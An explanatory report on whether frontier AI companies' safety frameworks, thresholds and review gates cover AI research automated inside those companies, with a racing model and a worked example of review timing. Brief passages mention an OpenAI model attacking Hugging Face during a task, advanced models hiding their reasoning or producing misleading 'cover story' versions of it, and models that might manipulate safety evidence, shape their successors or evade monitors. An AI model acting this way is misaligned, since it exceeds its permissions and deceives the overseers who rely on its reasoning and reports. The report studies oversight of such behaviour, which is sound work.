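# Will Today's AI Safety Commitments Govern Automated AI Research?

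## Which safety practices are at stake, and what would count as their surviving?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They have also promised to hold a model back if their safeguards are too weak for it, and to let outsiders check some of this work. Most of these promises were voluntary when the companies made them, and they date from a time when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research inside the same companies. The promises may carry over to the new way of working, or they may remain published but no longer affect how the research is done.

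### Four kinds of practice

The most visible practice is the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability paired with the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches them. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

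Third-party testing means that someone outside the company examines a model, or the company's argument that the model is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of the argument. Reviewers can disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR concluded that the section on AI research in a later Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

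A deployment gate is a check that a model must pass before a given use begins. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company does not deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. At the more severe "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Safety practices also include norms of caution, which are habits of holding back that do not depend on a written rule. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model that could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. In the Council on Foreign Relations opinion piece *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein cites the episode as one sign of how central the company has become to American national security.

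The four practices overlap. A gate is usually part of a framework, and an outside tester's findings may decide whether a model passes the gate. The loss of a habit of caution is harder to detect than a change to a framework, because anyone can compare an amended framework with the old version, while a company can drop a habit without leaving any trace.

### Where the commitments came from

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made the first joint promises when they told the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September, following the idea of a safety framework that METR had introduced that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four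 more joined later.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. This count makes the field look slightly better than it is. The Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA frameworks have no capability thresholds, and the latter two deal largely with risks in particular domains, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, rather than only with catastrophic risks.

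The policy texts also keep changing. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists eight versions up to May 2026, four of them from that year, starting with a comprehensive rewrite in February.

### How much of the research AI systems now do

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company can automate any of these stages to any degree, from asking a chatbot for hypotheses to deploying teams of AI systems that carry out all four.

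To put numbers on the degrees, the research group Epoch AI broke the job of a researcher at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the standard American database of occupations and their tasks.

| Rating | Degree | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up or polishing text |
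| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

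The step from level 3 to level 4 matters a good deal for safety practices. At level 3 a person handles the work in pieces and has many chances to notice that something is wrong, while at level 4 the same person mostly approves or rejects a finished product. A whole research programme at level 5 would amount to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that speed up the next round. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

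Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Anthropic's Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj adds that more than 90% of the work is rated "collaborates" or higher, and that Claude is not fully autonomous in any measured area.

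The rise is probably real, but the 26% figure is less reliable. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's work is rated "collaborates", just below the threshold, so a slightly stricter or looser reading of "close direction" could change the total substantially. A Claude model also made that judgment about work Claude had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

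In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it now had an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

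The same publication includes reasons to read the claim cautiously. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. OpenAI also relied on AI for part of the grading, as Anthropic did, and used an automated classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

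Later figures are consistent with this, though they measure slightly different things. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a share-offering document described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Agents at the company work six hours for every hour employees work, according to a study of its hiring covered in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. However, hours and code are inputs to research, and the hiring study cautions that more code is not necessarily better code.

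Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "patchy, voluntary releases". That description still fits, although Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its figures from inside the company. The two companies at least give consistent accounts, in which agents do much of the work and people choose the direction and approve the results.

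### Four tests of survival

Two people can look at the same rule and disagree about whether it has survived, because one is looking at the policy document and the other at what the company does. Four tests keep these things apart:

- Text: the rule is still in the company's policy, and its wording is as strong as before.
- Coverage: the rule applies to AI research inside the company, including research that AI systems carry out.
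- Decision: because of the rule, the company does something that it would otherwise not have done.
- Speed: the rule still does its job when research moves faster and produces more to check.

The text test is the easiest to apply, since anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but failing it does not always mean that safety has suffered. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testing is worse testing. That change fails the text test, but whether it reduced safety depends on how much the extra time improved the tests. Norms of caution have no text to compare, so the evidence for their survival has to come from the company's record of decisions.

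To cover automated research, a framework must first list it as a danger. Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison list AI research or self-improvement as a risk, while Meta's lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Even a framework that lists the risk does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself and uses to build the next one if its requirements apply only at public release.

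The decision test is harder to apply because companies seldom publish what they would have done without a rule, but OpenAI has released some figures that help. On 7 August 2026, it restricted a new model, Astra, to research environments with higher security because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning, a type of training, fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers moved some of their work to models outside the restriction.

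The restriction changed where OpenAI ran Astra and how much it used the model, which was the immediate purpose, but it barely changed the total amount of such training. The rule therefore passes the decision test if the goal is to secure a dangerous model, but not if the goal is to slow research down. Anyone applying the test has to specify which decision they mean.

Chan and colleagues' idea of an oversight gap is useful for the speed test. The gap is the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets, where oversight means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can widen the gap by increasing the need for oversight or reducing people's ability to provide it. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to review each week, and each decision may carry higher stakes if models improve faster. Meanwhile,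 a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept, and AI tools may take over some of the checking. A company may still decide that using this extra capacity for oversight takes too much time or money.

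Rules that require testing at fixed time intervals are especially vulnerable to faster AI progress. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have started to improve 1.9 times as fast. If a developer that tests its models every six months had the same speedup, each interval would contain as much progress as about eleven months did before. The developer would still be following its rule, but it would be testing about half as often relative to its models' progress.

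### A rule that survives only on paper

In 2024 an invented company, Norland AI, publishes a rule that a panel of five safety staff must review a new model's test results before the model goes into use. A review takes three weeks and Norland finishes two models a year, so the rule is a small burden. By 2027 AI agents do most of Norland's research and produce an improved research model every week.

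The rule is still on the website with its wording unchanged, so it passes the text test. But Norland's lawyers interpret "use" as use by customers. The agents start working with each new model on the day its training ends, without a panel review, so the rule fails on coverage. The panel meets only when Norland picks a model to sell, twice a year, and by then the sales department has announced the launch date. Nobody at Norland has broken the rule, but it has not changed any decision. When the panel once asked for a delay, Norland launched on schedule and put the request in an appendix.

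If Norland closed the lawyers' loophole, the panel would have to review every weekly model, and it would be too slow. Each review takes three weeks, so the backlog would grow by two models every three weeks. Norland could make its agents wait for the reviews, which would cut their pace by two-thirds. It could also pay for three panels, hand the reviews to AI systems, or accept the lawyers' reading of "use" and leave some models unreviewed.

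## Do the companies' written rules cover AI research done inside the company?

The companies' written rules only partly cover AI research done inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name automated research as a danger in their frameworks, while Meta and xAI did not in the versions that applied in December 2025. Once a model is a capable enough researcher, Google DeepMind promises to review its safety case before large-scale internal use. The other companies' rules mostly require them to guard such a model against theft or to write about its risks. OpenAI's framework also requires a halt, but only at a very high level of automation.

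### Why a check at release can come too late

The fictional company Norland avoided its own rule by interpreting "use" to mean use by customers. Real commitments had a similar weakness from the start, since the companies' July 2023 promises were about testing systems before release. That focus on release was reasonable when a model had little effect until customers used it.

A model that does research has much of its effect before release. Once training ends, staff and agents inside the company can use it to write code for the next training run, produce training data and help test other models. By the time the company decides whether to sell the model, a successor may already be in training, with any flaws that the older model introduced. If the company never sells the model, a check at release never takes place.

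Anthropic's recent models fit this pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the speed-up METR measured at the company were unreleased. Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it is a poor measure of speed, but there is little doubt that unreleased models were doing a lot of the work there.

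METR had described the problem in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A model can cause harm as soon as it exists, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that its developers did not intend. A test just before release comes after these dangers have begun. Outsiders cannot judge the danger because they do not know what the company is running. METR therefore wanted companies to test models earlier and to be more open about which models they have.

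A few months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a related argument in *AI behind closed doors* (2025). They were concerned that internal models can have access to the training pipeline and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model secretly working towards its own goals could use this access to shape its successors. A small group inside the company could also gain a great deal of power from a system that nobody outside knew about. Stix and colleagues proposed regular reporting and outside oversight.

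Both works were about what could happen. There is a reasonable case for putting the strictest check at release, because release exposes a model to millions of strangers, whereas a company knows its own staff, can log what they do and can switch the model off. That timing is roughly right for a danger such as help with biological weapons. The case is weaker for automated research, where the danger comes from permissions that no customer has, such as being able to change the code that trains the next model.

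The definition of an internal model also matters. Stix and colleagues meant a system available only to the company that built it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This definition is better for automated research, because a rule that covered only unreleased models would miss a publicly available model whose agents were rewriting the company's training code.

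### How the thresholds compare

An automated-research threshold is the point at which AI's contribution to AI development triggers extra duties. The table compares five companies. Anthropic's row is based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other rows are based on the framework versions in METR's December 2025 comparison, so they don't reflect any later changes.

| Company and version | Threshold | How the company measures it | What it triggers | Is internal use gated? | Who decides |
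|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A judgment about capabilities and about the observed or expected rate of progress | Planned security, logging and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay in some competitive situations | No general gate; a public analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust as well |
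| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Capability tests; for Critical, also a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At Critical | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
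| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Acceleration: AI has sped up AI progress substantially. Automation: AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Capability tests and the pace of progress | Stronger security and a safety case | Yes, before large-scale internal deployment | An internal governance body |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | None for AI research | Not applicable | Nothing specific to AI research | Not on these grounds | Not applicable |
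| xAI, as of December 2025 | None for AI research | Not applicable | Nothing specific to AI research | Not on these grounds | Not applicable |

The doubling in Anthropic's threshold means making as much progress in one year as the company would expect in two years at the earlier pace. Doubling the productivity of its researchers would not necessarily be enough. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain, which the company would have to achieve in one year to meet the threshold.

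Anthropic must also find it plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power, and that the trend is likely to speed up further. AI could be making research far faster than it would otherwise be without meeting this part of the threshold, if ordinary progress were slowing at the same time and the overall pace stayed steady.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers either a superhuman AI research scientist or a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. The second condition is roughly a fivefold speed-up, compared with Anthropic's twofold one, though the two companies use different baselines. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's.

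However, OpenAI's framework has stricter consequences. It requires a halt at Critical, while Anthropic's lower threshold leads mostly to plans and reports. OpenAI could double the pace of its research without reaching Critical. Its High threshold may apply much earlier, but for this category it mainly adds security requirements. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September does not settle whether the company has reached High, since an intern who needs direction is less capable than the good mid-career engineer used as the benchmark for that threshold.

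Another weakness of a threshold based on a company's pace is that it does not identify a model to hold back. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold because of its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it. These positions can all be reasonable, but a gate has to apply to something specific, such as a model or a research programme.

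In its framework, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. But the framework does not list automated research as a risk, so a model could transform Meta's own research without triggering that promise, as long as it did not also enable a cyber, chemical or biological attack. xAI's framework covers "loss of control", which could include a research agent that misbehaves. However, it sets no threshold for how much of the research AI does, and it lists only measures that xAI "may utilize".

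### Which duties would change how research is run

How useful a threshold is depends on what a company must do when a model reaches it. The company may have to secure the model, disclose something about it, justify using it, or stop.

Security duties are the most common. METR found rules for protecting model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks. These rules matter because a stolen research model could speed up someone else's programme. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect such models to roughly SL4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to withstand highly capable state hackers. But security rules do not in themselves limit what a company's own agents may do, and agents could still rewrite the training code inside a perfectly secure data centre.

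Some security measures apply to the research itself. In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then introduced sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, along with network isolation and continuous security testing. OpenAI also began to require enhanced monitoring of advanced models that can use external tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Researchers who run such a model must work within these limits.

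OpenAI adopted these controls after the attack and the early signs of Astra's cyber capabilities, not because a model had crossed the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI confirmed those signs on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which made Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Safeguards at that level apply during development, so a rule about hacking can restrict AI research inside a company, but only if the model used for the research is also good enough at hacking to reach that level.

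Anthropic's disclosure deadlines can fall after a model has started work. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, however long the model has already been in use. Anthropic also publishes a full risk report every three to six months, which must cover some unreleased models, including any it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But a model can be working the whole time Anthropic is writing the report, and recent training runs were close enough together that its successor might be working by then too.

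A duty to justify can change more, provided the company must make its argument before using the model and somebody can reject it. Google DeepMind's rule has this form. Its staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the company reviews it before any large-scale internal deployment. The requirement could delay research or force the company to change how it uses the model. Its effect depends heavily on what "large-scale" means, because a few hundred agents working on the training code might matter more than thousands answering routine questions.

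Anthropic sets out a demanding version of the same duty, but as a recommendation for the industry. A developer would have to argue convincingly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by this stage have produced much of the evidence for the argument, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

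Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures of their own. Otherwise, its plans at the threshold are less strict, although one would affect daily research. Under a goal called "eyes on everything", Anthropic intends to log all critical AI-development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap, including this one, as public goals rather than hard commitments.

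The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That fairly describes much of the section on automated research, but it undersells the procedures. Anthropic commits to publishing risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must approve each one. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, it also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These people could refuse, but the policy does not require an approved report before each new model starts doing research.

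A duty to stop has the most direct effect, but it is also the rarest duty for this risk. Of the six frameworks that METR found to cover AI research, all but Amazon's had some conditions for halting development in December 2025. Anthropic, one of the five, has since made its promise to delay depend on the competitive situation. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at its Critical level until safeguards exist remains the clearest example, but such a halt could be short. In Astra's case, OpenAI restricted some of the work in August and by 1 September had set out stronger safeguards for release.

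OpenAI has also taken a position outside its framework. It wrote in a blog post, covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening and that the company should not pursue it until it is safe. This position directly addresses the activity in question, but to be as useful as a rule in the framework, it would need a test for when research has become fully autonomous and someone responsible for applying that test.

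### Checks that companies make without a written gate

Companies check models before internal use, even where their frameworks do not require it. Charnock and colleagues note that before Anthropic made Mythos Preview widely available to its staff, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model behaved as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxing during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment.

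These practices may matter more than the wording of the frameworks, but a company can change them more easily. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic could still shorten a 24-hour test to six hours, but if the change was noteworthy, the company would have to disclose it, usually in the next report.

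Anthropic's legal compliance documents may be weaker than its voluntary policy. The company keeps separate compliance frameworks for laws such as California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk from internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the company's more detailed promises about internal models are in its voluntary policy, which it can amend more freely.

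In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite could turn the new controls on internal work into lasting rules, and could also change the self-improvement threshold before any model reaches it.

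### What developers should disclose, and what they publish now

If companies can use a model before anyone outside has examined it, outsiders at least need to know how the companies are using it. Charnock and colleagues propose questions that developers should answer about their internal models. Companies already publish answers to a few of these questions.

| Subject | What developers should disclose | Examples of what they have published |
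|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, how they score on AI-research tests, and how much internal computing they use | Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview before any release, including a jump in cyber capability |
| Use | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many training-pipeline changes an expert reviews | OpenAI's researchers used its Codex coding agent to monitor and debug a training run; Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform |
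| Safeguards | What monitoring and controls exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment | OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents; Anthropic has published how often its monitor blocks an action |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what happens after worrying behaviour | OpenAI has published a policy for employees who want to raise concerns |

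Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

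The question about expert review is the most relevant to automated research. If experts went from reviewing most changes to reviewing almost none, people would lose much of their direct control over what goes into the next model, even if every policy stayed the same. Charnock and colleagues give no example of a company that publishes the share of changes experts review. They also accept that it may be better to share this figure only with regulators, because publishing it could expose gaps in oversight.

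Anthropic has published some related numbers. Business Today reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These numbers show how much the monitors catch and how little of the work reaches a person through this route, but not how many harmful actions the monitors miss. That is why Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they have tested their safeguards.

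Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to a section in the document released with each new model, since that document leaves out research that did not contribute to the model. Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce. Reports triggered by a change may be more informative, but they rely on the company to notice and admit the change. If little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous report.

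Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. News that a company has moved much of its computing power into automated research could push its rivals to do the same. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument after METR's November investigation. He acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

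Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This would deal with most of the commercial and security concerns, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid looking for problems that they would then have to report. Readers also could not easily tell whether a summary was accurate. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a false statement would stay on the record, but they still want outsiders to check the claims. There is a precedent for this. While METR was preparing a report that it published in May 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it examine the strongest models they had in-house.

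## Why would faster research make safety commitments harder or easier to keep?

Faster research makes most safety commitments harder to keep. A check that takes a fixed number of weeks takes up a larger share of the time between models, and a pause of the same length delays more progress. But a company far ahead of its rivals can be more cautious, and AI can speed up safety work too. The balance depends mostly on how close the nearest rival is and how much of the checking AI can do.

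### Racing against a close rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

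The teams may also care who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level at this point is:

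leader's safety level = capability gap over the second team ÷ enmity

The maximum is 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the gap is only 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by setting its own just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, whereas letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (a 0.6 chance of an outcome it values at 0.5). The second team would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to respond. The leader is secure only once it has lowered its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can stay at 0.8, and with a gap of 0.5 or more it can be completely safe and still win.

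This model does not include time, but faster research can change the gap. If a company's AI speeds up only its own research, the gap widens and the company can take more precautions. It can take fewer if a rival gets equally good research agents and catches up. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development similarly depends partly on whether Anthropic has a clear lead.

The risk of disaster also depends on the number of teams and how much their capabilities differ. By the paper's formula, a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a 67% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the chance is 83%. With two teams whose capabilities can differ by twice as much, it is 42%, because skipping precautions is less likely to decide the race. Faster research could raise this risk if it increased what a team gained by skipping a week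 of tests but left the differences between teams unchanged.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. A company may cut corners if it learns from a rival's disclosures that the rival is close behind. Publishing what internal models can do therefore has a real drawback, but this is not a strong argument for secrecy, because companies also need information about one another to reach and check agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

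The racing model's numbers are not forecasts, because precautions in the model only slow a team down. A real AI company sells one model after another, and an accident can drive away customers long before anyone wins a race. Some safety work also makes products better. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability.

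Rivals could also agree to slow down together. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a shared limit on self-improving AI would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage" if it only slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast. This is plausible if everyone slows down by a similar amount, because the gaps between them would stay roughly the same. But the report also says that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump are obstacles to such an agreement. Without one, Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to keep reducing their precautions little by little, each in response to the last cut by another team.

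### A six-week review at three speeds

Faster research can weaken a safety check even if a company has no rivals. Take a company that finishes a new generation of its model every 26 weeks and spends six weeks reviewing each one. The review stays the same while research speeds up:

| Pace of research | Time between generations | Six-week review as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 26 weeks | 23% |
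| Twice as fast | 13 weeks | 46% |
| Five times as fast | 5.2 weeks | 115% |

At five times the old pace, the company finishes the next model before it finishes reviewing the last one. It could prevent a backlog by hiring a second team to run two reviews at once, but each review would still take six weeks. If the reviewers found a serious flaw at the end, the flawed model might already have helped build its successor.

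The company could instead refuse to use any model for research until its review was complete. Each cycle would then consist of the review followed by the building work. A cycle would take 32 weeks at the old pace and 11.2 weeks if building were five times as fast, so overall progress would be a little less than three times as fast, rather than five. As the agents get faster, the review takes up a larger share of each cycle, and shortening it becomes more tempting.

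In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures falling behind capabilities, which they thought was arguably happening already. They estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so the lag affects new safeguards as well as reviews. If the pace of research doubled, models would improve as much in those two years as they would have in four at the old pace.

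Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that at the current pace, a new model that significantly raised the stakes of misuse and misalignment would appear every couple of weeks. Not all of these would be full generations, but the company could easily produce three such models during a six-week review. The blogger thezvi reproduced Carroll's comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

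AI agents can do some of the reviewing, such as writing tests, running them and reading the logs, much faster than people can. Suppose AI does half of the six-week review five times as fast and cannot shorten the other half, which consists of expert discussion and tests by outsiders. The review would then take 3.6 weeks, or 69% of a 5.2-week generation. Even if AI did its half instantly, the review would take three weeks, or 58% of the generation. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of the work fivefold, the review would take about 1.7 weeks, or 32%.

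To get back to the original 23%, the company would have to finish the whole review in 1.2 weeks, which means speeding up every part of it as much as the research. That may be possible for routine tests, but is much less likely for judgments about whether the evidence is good enough. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust them, and establishing that trust takes time. Later models may also need longer reviews. Developers have often caught misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, which is quick. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources familiar with the companies' internal debates who said that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading "cover story" versions of it. Reviewers who cannot rely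 on written reasoning have to use slower methods.

A company can avoid some of this work by adjusting each review to how much the model has changed. If ten weekly models are almost identical, it can reasonably examine one thoroughly and check the others for differences. This does not help in the example above, where each new model is a full generation ahead of the last. It also requires someone to decide that a change is small before the full tests have shown whether it is.

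### What a pause costs

A company that pauses research for six weeks loses six weeks of progress. If research doubles in speed, the same pause loses as much progress as the company used to make in 12 weeks, and at five times the speed, 30 weeks. An executive who was willing to pause last year may refuse this year, even if the danger and the length of the pause are the same. Companies take this loss seriously. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, quotes a warning in the company's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

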